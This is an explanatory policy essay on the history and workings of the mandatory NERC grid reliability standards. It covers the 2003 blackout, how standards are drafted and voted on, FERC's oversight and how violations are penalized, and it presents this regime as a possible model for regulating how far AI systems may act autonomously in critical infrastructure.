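# Mandatory NERC reliability standards as a model for overseeing AI autonomy

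## How did the 2003 blackout turn voluntary grid rules into law?

NERC reliability standards are the binding technical rules for operating, planning and securing the high-voltage electricity grid in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes and enforces them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, must approve each standard before it becomes binding. For nearly four decades NERC's rules had no legal force. Congress changed that with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, passed two years after the worst blackout in the country's history.

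A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private body that makes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government supervisor. American stock exchanges worked this way long before electric utilities did. Several writers have proposed an SRO for artificial intelligence, mostly to vet the release of the most capable AI models. The grid example suggests that an SRO could instead set how far AI systems may act on their own in critical infrastructure.

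AI autonomy means how far an AI system may act without a person's approval. It has four steps, which are easiest to see with software that watches a power network and detects an overloaded line:

- Advising: the software recommends cutting off some customers to relieve the line, and the operator does the rest.
- Acting after approval: the software prepares the switching commands and sends them once the operator agrees.
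- Acting unless vetoed: the software announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time.
- Acting alone: the software sends the commands, and the operator learns of them afterwards.

When an operator is absent, busy or confused, software that needs approval does nothing, while software that can act unless vetoed goes ahead. On August 14, 2003, the operators in charge of northern Ohio's grid were confused for about an hour and a half.

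### One machine with thousands of owners

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the North American grid as one large, interconnected machine, run at the time by nearly 3,500 utility organizations. Strictly, there are three machines, one each for the East, the West and most of Texas, with only a few small links between them. The utilities within each depend on one another for two physical reasons. First, utilities could not store electricity economically in large amounts, so generators had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Second, operators cannot route alternating current the way a telephone company routes a call. The current divides among all the available paths, with more of it taking those with lower impedance (opposition to the current). When one line drops out, its flow moves at once to the lines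 still running, whoever owns them. A company that neglects its equipment can therefore overload a neighbor's lines even if the neighbor has done everything right.

Devices called relays protect the equipment by measuring the current and voltage on a line and automatically disconnecting, or "tripping", it when the readings indicate a short circuit. Usually this isolates the damage. But if the remaining lines are already heavily loaded, the extra flow can trip them too, and every trip adds to the load on the lines still in service. The task force concluded that no human intervention can stop such a cascading outage once it is under way.

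The main defense against blackouts is the N-1 criterion, which requires operators to run the system so that it would survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After any loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to that condition. This was already NERC policy in 2003, but NERC could not compel anyone to follow it.

### Compliance by peer pressure

In 1962 an informal committee of utility operating staff began issuing voluntary "operating guides". Three years later a blackout left much of the Northeast without power for about thirteen hours. Congress then considered the Electric Power Reliability Act of 1967, which would have given the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, more authority over reliability. The utilities opposed the bill and proposed their own council instead, arguing that such a diverse industry could provide better-informed critics of its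 own work than the bill would. In June 1968 twelve regional and area utility organizations signed the agreement that created NERC, whose "C" then stood for "Council".

Accounts of this bargain differ in tone. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by lawyers at FERC but not on its behalf, presents the council as the product of the Commission's own recommendations. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, says the industry proposed the council to forestall federal regulation. Both accounts can be true, since the Commission negotiated with the utilities and then accepted their offer.

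For the next three decades NERC published criteria, reviewed its members' practices and relied on peer pressure. Rick Sergel, NERC's president from 2005 to 2009, later explained that an industry might police itself this way because the grid is "only as strong as its weakest link", so every owner wants its neighbors to be careful. Macey and colleagues add that utilities had a financial incentive, since each held a monopoly in its territory and could charge its customers for spending on reliability, plus a profit. Customers and regulators also knew whom to blame for an outage.

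Competition eroded these conditions. A 1978 law made utilities buy power from certain small generators, and the utilities worried that these producers would ignore the reliability rules. NERC reviewed its role and decided to stay voluntary, with no power to punish members. Then the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and a series of FERC orders opened the transmission lines to independent power producers. In some regions, companies could no longer count on recovering what they spent on reliability, though everyone connected to the grid still benefited from that spending. In 1996, a local transmission failure in Idaho grew into a blackout that affected two million people in fourteen states, as well as parts of Canada and Mexico.

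### A finished draft by 1999

Two panels examined the problem at about the same time. One was a task force that the Department of Energy convened in January 1997 and that issued its final report in September 1998. It found the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable" once companies could no longer recover their reliability costs through regulated rates. It also feared that established utilities would use reliability rules against their new competitors. Power marketers had filed a complaint in 1997 about NERC's requirement to "tag" electricity transactions, which they said let utilities discriminate against them. The task force still recommended that a self-regulating body, "such as a reformed NERC", write the rules and that FERC oversee it. Fifteen of its 28 recommendations dealt with turning NERC into that body.

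NERC's own expert panel recommended much the same design in December 1997. An independent board would run an organization with authority to set reliability standards, measure compliance and enforce them, and government agencies would supervise it. Self-regulation would keep the engineers' expertise inside the organization. First and Faugust call this "audited self-regulatory organization" the blueprint for the later law and trace the idea to securities regulation. Under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers required firms or individuals to register, punished those who broke the rules and heard their appeals. NERC reorganized along these lines before any statute required it, replacing its board of industry representatives with an independent one.

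NERC had a stake in who oversaw reliability. As early as 1991, its president wrote to members of Congress and their staff to express concern about proposals to give FERC responsibility for reliability, and offered an amendment that left that responsibility with NERC. The SRO design addressed a real defect in the voluntary system, and it also kept NERC in charge.

Agreeing on the wording took longer, mainly because of disputes over the role of regional bodies and the balance between state and federal power. NERC, its stakeholders and the Department of Energy merged the competing drafts into one, and NERC's board approved the consensus text on February 1, 1999. An unusually broad group supported the text, including the trade associations of investor-owned utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives, independent producers and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron.

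The text then went into the Clinton administration's electricity bill (S. 1047), a second Senate bill (S. 516) and a House bill (H.R. 2050). Congress passed none of them. The bills would have restructured the whole electricity industry, and the reliability text could become law only if the rest of the package did, which may explain why it failed despite having many supporters.

### August 14, 2003

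The afternoon was hot but not unusual in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, responsible for monitoring a wider region, was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). At about 12:15, the program MISO used to estimate the state of its network began giving bad results. An analyst fixed the fault but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. A second data problem followed, and the program was effectively out of service until 16:04. At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a FirstEnergy generating unit on Lake Erie, shut down, which left Cleveland and Akron more dependent on imported power.

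Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The system was not set up to warn of such a failure, and the operators took the silence to mean that all was well. When American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, called at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's staff found no sign of it on their own equipment and did not pursue it. The server that hosted the alarms went down at 14:41. The stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms still did not work, and the technicians did not check with the control room.

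Three major lines then failed in 36 minutes:

- At 15:05:41 the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped while carrying 44% of its rated load.
- At 15:32:03 the Hanna-Juniper line tripped at 88%.
- At 15:41:35 the Star-South Canton line tripped for good at 93% of its emergency rating.

Each power line had touched a tree, and a tree-trimming crew working nearby saw one of the contacts. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force firmly blamed the trees, which had grown so far into the space below the wires that the lines hit them under loads well within the permitted limits. Popular accounts often blame the sagging that occurs when lines heat up.

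The loss of Harding-Chamberlin put FirstEnergy in breach of the N-1 criterion, and it had 30 minutes to get back within it. Its operators did not know the line was gone, and MISO, without its estimating tool, could not work out what would overload next. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM, the coordinator for its region, to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the investigators later calculated that this one would have done little good.

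Load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system, could have helped. According to the investigators' simulations, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept a crucial fourth line, Sammis-Star, in service. Later, 1,500 megawatts would have been necessary. Alison Silverstein, who helped lead the investigation, told reporters that with such a cut the blackout "would have been a local Ohio problem" (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, 2004). The final report is less consistent about the deadline. One passage suggests that 15:46 may already have been too late, and another that a cut at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout.

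FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load and a duty to do so under NERC's policies, but they never tried. The company also had no automatic load-shedding scheme, though some utilities in the Northeast, Ontario and the West did. In terms of the four steps, those utilities had already let simple machines act alone under conditions that engineers had set in advance.

At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the company's technicians, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers". Four minutes later the operator of the Perry nuclear plant called a third time to warn that the unit was close to shutting down. By then smaller lines were failing one after another under the diverted load and much of Akron was losing power, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

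The overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57, although it had touched nothing. Its high current and low voltage looked the same to the relay as a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line, as designed. That cut the main path for power into northern Ohio from the southeast. Within about three minutes, the other big lines from the south and west had also tripped, and electricity surged the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, to reach Detroit and Cleveland. Relays along the way reacted to the surge as if it were a fault. By 16:10:46, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet its demand, and it broke into smaller islands. Some of these, including most of New England, happened to have enough generation to keep the power on. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants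 had shut down.

The blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The task force estimated the US cost at between $4 billion and $10 billion, and many later accounts use the top of that range. Macey and colleagues cite a count of nearly 100 deaths in New York City alone.

### The rules that companies broke, and the rule that did not exist

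NERC's investigators identified seven violations of its voluntary policies, which the task force published in its final report.

| Organization | What NERC's policies required | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Return the system to a safe state after losing a line | Operators took no such action after Harding-Chamberlin tripped |
| FirstEnergy | Tell neighboring systems about an emergency | Operators did not adequately do so |
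| FirstEnergy | Use analysis tools to assess the condition of the system | Staff did not use them |
| FirstEnergy | Have monitoring equipment that alerts operators to important changes | The equipment was inadequate |
| MISO | Warn other reliability coordinators of possible problems | MISO gave no warning |
| MISO | Monitor the grid with real-time data | MISO relied on data that were not real-time |
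| MISO and PJM | Have joint procedures for problems near their common boundary | They had none |

The table does not include tree trimming because NERC had no standard for clearing vegetation. A consultant's study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's five-year trimming cycle was in line with common industry practice. The task force argued that a company could not meet NERC's general duty to maintain its equipment ratings without managing its trees, but no rule specified a clearance distance or a trimming schedule. A penalty for breaking NERC's existing rules therefore might not have applied to inadequate tree trimming, the most direct cause of the three line failures. Many of NERC's other policies were also vague. The task force found that some left so much room for interpretation that FirstEnergy could read them as allowing inadequate practices, and that NERC and the industry had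 known of such gaps but moved slowly to close them.

The task force traced this to the way NERC was built. Members decided the content of the rules by vote. Companies paid dues to regional councils, which funded NERC's budget of $13 million a year. A company that failed an audit did not have to fix anything. The task force therefore made 46 recommendations, including new funding independent of the industry and an enforceable standard on tree clearance. The first, which it called the most important, was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. It told Congress to do this by enacting the reliability provisions already in two pending bills, H.R. 6 and S. 2095.

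### An old text finds its votes

The Energy Policy Act became law sixteen months later, on August 8, 2005. It added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the statute that gives FERC its authority over electricity. The new section let FERC certify a single "electric reliability organization" to develop and enforce binding standards, a role NERC has held since 2006. First and Faugust report that Congress adopted NERC's consensus language "almost verbatim". In their view, the blackout created the political momentum that earlier efforts had lacked.

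The design for mandatory standards was complete by early 1999 and had failed repeatedly in Congress by the summer of 2003. Nobody can show that it would have kept failing without the blackout, but Congress's willingness to act changed far more after August 14 than the content of the proposal did. This matters for anyone who expects an AI accident to produce a regulator, because much of the work had been done before the blackout. Lawmakers already had a text that most of the affected companies had accepted, and an organization that had spent years preparing to carry it out.

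This history also explains a weakness in the law. The industry had helped write the solution available to Congress, which was designed for a problem of the 1990s, and no rival design was nearly as far along. Macey and colleagues argue that competition was already undermining the case for self-regulation when the panels met in 1997, and that NERC's lobbying helped entrench it anyway. The 2003 investigators had found NERC too dependent on the companies it oversaw, but the remedy was to give NERC more power under closer supervision. The Act made standards enforceable but left NERC to write them, including the missing one on keeping trees away from power lines.

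## Who writes a binding reliability standard, and who can overrule it?

Under section 215, the standards that NERC writes need FERC's approval. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one. Much of the friction between the two has come from this arrangement.

The law also limits what a standard may cover. Standards apply to the bulk-power system, meaning the interconnected high-voltage grid and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not to local distribution. They can govern how companies operate existing equipment (including how utilities cut off customers during a shortage), protect it from cyberattack and design planned additions. They cannot require anyone to build new lines or power plants, even to prevent a shortage.

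### Drafting and voting

A project begins with a written request or an order from FERC. A Standards Committee manages the work and reports to NERC's board. Each of ten industry segments elects two of the committee's members, according to NERC's *Nominations and Elections*. Volunteers from the companies that must comply have traditionally written the text. Shockley, who runs a consultancy that advises such companies, argues in *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing* that this was slow but put practical judgment directly into the rules. NERC then publishes the draft for comment and puts it to an industry vote. If the draft fails, the drafters revise it and try again.

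The ten segments are:

- transmission owners
- regional grid operators
- utilities that supply customers
- utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines
- generators
- brokers and power marketers
- large customers
- small customers
- government bodies
- regional entities, the six organizations to which NERC delegates audits and enforcement, together with similar regional bodies

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) sets out the arithmetic. A segment's support is its yes votes divided by its yes and no votes together. NERC then takes a weighted average across the segments. A segment that casts ten or more votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has a weight of 0.1 for each vote:

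total support = sum of (weight × segment's support) ÷ sum of weights

The draft passes if at least 75% of the ballot pool (the voters who signed up for that ballot) return a ballot and total support reaches two-thirds. Abstentions count toward the 75% but not toward support. If ten equally weighted segments vote, six at 80% in favor and four at 40%, total support is (6 × 80% + 4 × 40%) ÷ 10 = 64%, so the draft fails.

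In one of NERC's hypothetical examples, transmission owners cast 240 of the 462 yes and no votes but determine only an eighth of the result, because eight segments voted. The simple count is 75% in favor, but the weighted result is 69%. In another example, a draft with 83% support fails because only 64% of the pool returned a ballot.

In the ballot on CIP-014-3, a revision of the physical security standard, 147 voters said yes and 108 said no. Weighted support was 60.75%, according to NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*, too low for the revision to pass. The only large customer in the pool did not vote. Small customers and government bodies cast one vote each, so customers and governments together had about 3% of the total weight, while utilities, generators and power marketers had 78%. The weighting formula stops the most numerous companies from outvoting everyone else, but it does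 not preserve the influence of groups that don't vote. This result fits Macey and colleagues' argument that NERC's structure favors established companies, though it is only one ballot.

Other drafts pass easily. In July 2026, a revised rule on how solar, wind and battery plants must stay connected during disturbances won 88.12% approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), although the council voted against it.

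### From NERC's board to FERC

If a draft wins the vote, NERC's board of trustees decides whether to send it to FERC. Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, while giving them and other interested groups fair representation in choosing its trustees. The industry has a large part in writing the rules, but its representatives do not sit on the board that adopts them.

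FERC may approve a standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Congress assembled this test from older parts of the Federal Power Act that dealt with matters such as electricity prices. None of those parts concerned reliability, as First and Faugust point out, so FERC had to work out what the words meant for a technical rule, which it did in Order No. 672, its 2006 regulation on the new law. Under the order, a standard should set a specific reliability goal and a technically sound way to reach it. Companies should be able to tell whether the standard applies to them, what it requires and how an auditor would measure compliance. A standard does not have to require the best available practice, and NERC may consider cost. But FERC warned against compromises that merely adopt the "lowest common denominator", the least effective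 practice in use in North America.

The law also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, but FERC may not defer to NERC on a standard's effect on competition. The exception addresses the power marketers' complaints of the 1990s.

FERC has never given a formula for how much weight is "due", but it decided in 2006 that the phrase does not create a presumption in NERC's favor, so NERC has to justify each proposal. In 2010 FERC added that if NERC does not explain its technical reasoning, there is "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to". FERC also refused to presume that a standard was acceptable because NERC had used a drafting process accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that sets norms for such processes.

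When a proposed standard arrives, FERC has four options:

- Approve it.
- Approve it and separately order NERC to change it.
- Ask for more information before deciding.
- Remand it, which means returning it to NERC for further work.

FERC can also act before NERC has proposed anything. Under section 215(d)(5), it may issue a directive ordering NERC to submit a new or changed standard on a specific matter. FERC's regulations let it set a deadline, but it must leave time for public participation.

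None of these powers lets FERC replace NERC's wording with its own. If FERC rejects even part of a proposed standard, the law requires it to send the standard back, and FERC acknowledged in Order No. 672 that it "cannot change" the text. Congress followed the design of the 1990s, which left technical drafting to the industry's engineers. FERC has more control over NERC's internal procedures. It can propose its own changes to them and put those changes into effect after notice and comment.

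Even after FERC approves a standard, companies may have years to prepare. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a standard against coordinated cyberattacks on smaller facilities. The order took effect on May 26, 2026, but enforcement begins on July 1, 2029, according to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation by the regional entity for Texas.

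### The first 107 standards

In its first submission, NERC proposed 107 standards, many of them converted from its old voluntary rules. In Order No. 693, issued in 2007, FERC approved 83, held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information, and remanded none. But it found that many of the approved standards needed significant improvement, and it ordered changes to 56 of them. The order contained more than 330 directives.

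One commenter objected that Congress had never given FERC a power to "approve but modify". FERC answered that it was taking two separate actions, each of which the law allowed. It approved the standard as written, and then it ordered a new version. Companies therefore had to follow the imperfect rule while NERC redrafted it, whereas a remand would have left them with no binding rule.

FERC kept to this approach. In 2008 it approved NERC's first cybersecurity standards and directed 106 changes to them. Between January 2007 and March 2016 it issued 819 directives on standards, in 76 orders. First and Faugust count only seven remands up to 2025, covering three standards, three official interpretations and one definition. One of the three standards would have allowed planners to rely on cutting off customers after a single equipment failure, a provision FERC called vague and unenforceable.

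The industry complained that such detailed directives amounted to writing the rules. Companies also had to lend engineers to many drafting teams at once, and NERC's board spent much of its time deciding which changes to tackle first. FERC replied that its directives described a concern and one acceptable way to deal with it. NERC could choose another solution if it showed that the alternative would work at least as well. That left NERC a real choice, but any alternative had to match FERC's solution, so FERC could determine much of what a rule would do even though it had no power to draft one.

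### What if the industry votes no?

In 2010 FERC reviewed NERC's first three years in its new role. Industry groups used the review to argue that FERC was undermining NERC's independence and not giving its expertise due weight. FERC replied that "independence" meant independence from the companies NERC regulates, not from the agency that supervises it. FERC also complained that NERC had responded to only about 15% of the directives in Order No. 693.

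The ballot made this worse, because a standard drafted to meet a FERC directive normally had to go through the same vote as any other draft. Companies that disliked what FERC had ordered could vote against every version NERC produced. FERC pointed to a project that voting had delayed indefinitely. In March 2010 it ordered NERC to change its Rules of Procedure so that a vote could no longer prevent NERC from complying with a directive. FERC said that using the ballot to block a directive was a "misuse" of the process that would thwart the goal of the 2005 law.

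NERC, trade associations and others asked FERC to reconsider the order. They argued that it would let FERC dictate the content of standards, which they said Congress had left to NERC. They also argued that it would make the requirement for an open and balanced process meaningless and prevent NERC from using its technical judgment. Some argued that NERC only had to *consider* what FERC asked for, and would have done its duty even if its members concluded that a new standard was a bad idea.

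FERC denied the requests but said it would not prescribe the text, and that NERC could still propose an equally effective alternative. The law required an open process, but not the voting procedure NERC had chosen. FERC rejected the claim that NERC need only consider a directive. NERC had to respond, though it could decide how. Anyone who thought a directive was wrong could ask FERC to reconsider it and then go to court. Once the directive was final, NERC had to comply.

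On this last point, the wording of the law favors FERC. Section 215 lets it "order" NERC to submit a standard, which implies that NERC must comply. The industry had a stronger argument about the amount of detail in FERC's directives, and FERC did issue fewer directives after 2010.

NERC wrote the required change, now section 321 of its Rules of Procedure, and FERC approved it in 2011. If the normal process does not produce a draft that responds to a directive, NERC's board has three options:

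- It can return the draft to the Standards Committee with instructions.
- It can hold a technical conference and then a new vote, in which the draft needs only 60% support.
- It can tell the Standards Committee or NERC's staff to prepare a draft that complies.

The draft with 64% support in the earlier example fails an ordinary vote, but the same 64% would be enough if FERC had ordered the standard and the board had called a new vote under section 321. The third option lets the board proceed even when the industry will not agree at all. NERC's board used section 321 to send a cold weather standard to FERC without ballot approval, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reported. An earlier version, EOP-012-2, had failed two ballots when the Standards Committee agreed to shorten the next voting period, according to RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened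 Ballots*.

The industry can therefore stop a standard that FERC has not ordered. When FERC has issued a directive, the industry can influence the text and delay it, but it cannot block the standard if NERC's board is willing to overrule the vote. FERC has used directives to start work on threats that NERC had not dealt with, including solar storms, physical attacks on substations and insecure equipment from suppliers. First and Faugust infer from these cases that FERC steps in when a threat is serious and FERC doubts that NERC will act in time.

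### New drafting rules, same two-thirds

The next reform came from NERC. Henry writes in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* that difficult projects in 2024 on winter preparation and on solar and wind plants showed that the process needed to change. NERC's board set up a task force to modernize it in February 2025. One option the task force considered was a "notice and comment" process, according to NERC's *White Paper One page Summary*. Federal agencies make rules this way, publishing a draft and taking comments before deciding without a vote. The task force kept the vote, and NERC's board accepted its final recommendations in February 2026. Shockley describes the main changes.

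| Step | Existing process | Planned process |
|---|---|---|
| Request | NERC accepts requests at any time | NERC accepts requests twice a year, with a faster track for FERC directives and urgent board projects |
| First draft | Industry volunteers write it | NERC's staff write it with AI tools and check the output, then a pool of more than 75 experts refines it |
| Building agreement | The team revises the draft between ballots | NERC takes comments and holds nonbinding straw polls before the ballot |
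| Vote | Ballots can continue through many revisions | Members who took part in a comment period vote once, with at most one repeat |
| Support needed | Two-thirds, weighted by segment | Two-thirds, weighted by segment |

The Standards Committee would close, and a new subcommittee and NERC's staff would take over its work. None of this was in force in August 2026, and NERC planned to phase it in through 2027. The companies also vote on the new rules, in an industry ballot that Coyne lists for October 16 to 26, 2026. Such votes can delay a change. An earlier set of changes to the process passed only on its second ballot, by 183 votes to 7, according to RTO Insider's *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*.

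Shockley supports the reform but worries about who will control the AI tool. Whoever chooses its reference material and writes its instructions will influence every standard before an outside engineer sees it. Human checkers can catch errors in a draft but may not notice what it leaves out. Outside experts and voters can still object, but they will have fewer chances to force a rewrite. FERC's review would not change, because the law requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's expertise no matter who at NERC writes the first draft.

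### Which companies must comply?

Section 215 applies to all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system. Owners and operators are fairly easy to identify, but almost everyone uses the grid in some sense. FERC excluded ordinary retail customers but otherwise declined to define "user", saying any definition would be either too broad to help or too narrow.

NERC lists each company in its registry by what it does, such as owning generators or operating transmission lines, and notifies it that it must comply. The company, now a registered entity, then checks the "applicability" section of each standard to see which ones cover its function. A company that objects can appeal within NERC and then to FERC. First and Faugust count about 35 such appeals since 2007, of which about ten reached FERC.

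Size thresholds exclude most small facilities. The general rule covers transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more. It also covers generators connected at that voltage if a single unit exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of capacity close to megawatts, or if the whole plant exceeds 75 MVA. Even below these limits, NERC will register any entity "reasonably deemed material" to the reliability of the bulk-power system.

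First and Faugust explain that FERC's authority over reliability extends to the limits of the bulk-power system, while NERC's standards normally cover only the equipment within it that meets NERC's thresholds, which NERC calls the "bulk electric system". In 2007 FERC accepted NERC's narrower definition "for at least an initial period" and left open what to do about the rest of the bulk-power system.

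A blackout that June exposed a problem with how NERC defined the equipment its standards cover. Lightning struck at or near a substation in Astoria, Queens, and the disturbance cut off power to 137,000 customers in New York City. The lines involved ran at 138 kV, well above the threshold. But NERC's definition let each regional entity add its own criteria, and the Northeast's criteria allowed these lines to count as local distribution, which the standards don't cover. Three other regions had their own variations. In 2010 FERC directed NERC to revise the definition and suggested ending this regional discretion. NERC did so, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 2015, relying on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

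Many solar farms, wind farms and batteries were too small to have to register with NERC. None of them was important on its own, but a single fault on the grid could make many of them shut down or stop supplying power at the same moment. NERC had published voluntary guidance, which FERC considered inadequate. In 2022 FERC decided that unregistered plants should be on the registry if together they had a material effect, and it told NERC to work out how. NERC set a new threshold to include plants with a total capacity of at least 20 MVA, connected at 60 kV or more. It expected this to cover about 97.5% of solar, wind and battery plants on the bulk-power system. The registry, which had usually held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, grew to more than 1,800.

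FERC is moving to extend mandatory reliability standards to data centers. As early as 2006, it rejected a definition of "user" that might have left out a large industrial customer able to affect the grid directly. Since 2022, NERC (2026) has analyzed numerous events in which "computational loads", such as data centers, disconnected without warning, causing losses that planning studies had not predicted. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that on July 16, 2026, FERC directed NERC to submit standards and registry criteria for these customers by the end of the year. NERC proposed registering the owners and operators of such facilities separately, according to AMPYX CYBER's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026).

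The draft standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) explains that they would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kV or more, including AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The rules would regulate a data center as a large electricity customer that might suddenly disconnect, but would not govern what the AI models inside it may do.

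### Funding and Canada

Section 215 replaced the old system of company dues. NERC must now divide its costs fairly among the people and businesses that use electricity. The aluminum producer Alcoa challenged NERC's method, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2009. FERC approves NERC's budget and business plan every year and monitors its spending. Under a 2013 settlement that followed an audit, NERC also reports how its actual costs compare with its budget. Companies can no longer pressure NERC by withholding dues, but FERC has gained another way to influence NERC, which writes the standards.

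Canada shares the interconnected grid, but FERC has no authority there. The 2005 law therefore required NERC to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico. Canadian authorities set up parallel arrangements that recognize NERC as the reliability organization, and NERC has agreements with the provinces and the national energy regulator. NERC also works in northern Baja California, in Mexico.

FERC's approval makes a standard enforceable only in the United States. Canadian authorities act under their own laws, and the standard's text sometimes has to differ there. In August 2026 NERC was holding a ballot on Canadian revisions to EOP-012-3, a cold weather standard already in effect in the United States.

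## How are violations found and punished?

Companies report most violations themselves. In the first half of 2025, NERC and the regional entities received 863 reports of possible violations, and companies had found nearly 80% of them through their own checks, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Mid-Year Report* (2025). NERC sees a high volume of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at catching their own mistakes.

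That may be right, but the 80% is a share of the violations that somebody found. It leaves out problems that companies overlooked or kept quiet about. An increase in reports is also hard to interpret. In the western region, companies reported 50% more of their own violations of the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which cover cyber and physical security, than they had four years earlier. *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from the western regional entity, WECC, lists factors that affect such numbers, including stronger internal checks, new versions of standards and compliance problems shared by related companies.

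### From discovery to penalty

A violation can come to light in several ways:

- Self-report: the company tells its regional entity about a violation it has found.
- Self-log: a company with approved internal checks records minor violations in a log instead of filing a separate report on each.
- Audit: the regional entity examines the company's records and interviews its staff on a chosen set of standards.
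- Spot check: the regional entity looks at a few requirements outside the audit schedule.
- Investigation: the regional entity, NERC or FERC looks into a blackout, a complaint or another sign of trouble.

NERC's rules require an audit at least every three years for the organizations that run the grid in real time: reliability coordinators, transmission operators, and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal within an area. For other organizations, the regional entity assesses how much harm each could do to the grid, then decides how often to audit it and what to cover.

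Once a regional entity learns of a possible violation, it screens the report and the company starts fixing the problem. The fix, called mitigation, has to correct the violation and make a repeat less likely. For a more serious violation, the company submits a formal mitigation plan, and the regional entity checks that the company carried it out. Over the past five years, about 80% of completed mitigation was finished within six months of the report.

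Nearly all penalty cases end in a settlement. First and Faugust examined 1,025 violations that NERC filed publicly in a short spreadsheet format between 2011 and 2020 and found that only 44 had no settlement agreement. A company that disputes a finding can ask for a hearing and appeal within NERC, but few do.

NERC must file a notice of each penalty with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. If neither happens, the penalty takes effect. In practice NERC sends a batch of notices every month, and FERC's staff read them before FERC announces that it will not review them further. FERC has reexamined the whole factual record of a case only once, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 penalty. It has also decided a few cases in which the parties agreed on the facts but not on the law. A company that loses at FERC can go to a federal appeals court.

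FERC rarely changes an individual penalty. It has had much more influence by telling NERC what it must record, publish and submit. FERC can also penalize a company without going through NERC.

### How large is a penalty?

Section 215 requires a penalty to "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and to take account of the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. NERC's guidelines turn this into a calculation that starts with two ratings:

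- The violation risk factor is lower, medium or high. Each requirement has one before anybody breaks it, based on the harm that a violation could do.
- The violation severity level is lower, moderate, high or severe. It measures how far the company fell short of the requirement.

The two ratings together set a dollar range for the penalty. In NERC's original guidelines, the range was $1,000 to $3,000 when both ratings were at their lowest and $20,000 to $1 million when both were at their highest. The regional entity picks a starting figure within the range and adjusts it. Earlier violations, deliberate violations and attempts at concealment raise the penalty. Self-reporting, cooperation and a good compliance program can lower it.

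Suppose a transmission company misses the deadline for testing a tenth of its relays. The risk factor might be high, because a faulty relay may fail to isolate a short circuit, and the severity level might be moderate, because the company tested the rest on time. The company gets credit for finding the lapse itself and testing the relays within a month. But it had missed the same deadline three years earlier and had promised a reminder system that didn't work, which counts against it.

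SERC, the regional entity for the Southeast, weighed a similar mix of factors in a case reproduced by the compliance firm Certrec. SERC increased the penalty because the fix for an earlier violation had failed to detect or prevent the new one. It gave the company credit for cooperating and treated the company's compliance program as neutral.

The regional entity also rates the risk the violation actually posed to the grid as minimal, moderate or serious. Breaking a high-risk requirement can pose minimal risk if, for example, a second relay was protecting the same line. This rating strongly affects whether there is a penalty.

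The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day. The maximum in force on the day of the penalty applies, even if the violation happened years earlier. FERC raised the limit from $1,544,521 in a 2025 rule in the Federal Register. The new figure was still current in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. Agencies normally raise such limits every year in line with consumer prices. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) explains that the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increases because a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from releasing the October 2025 consumer price index.

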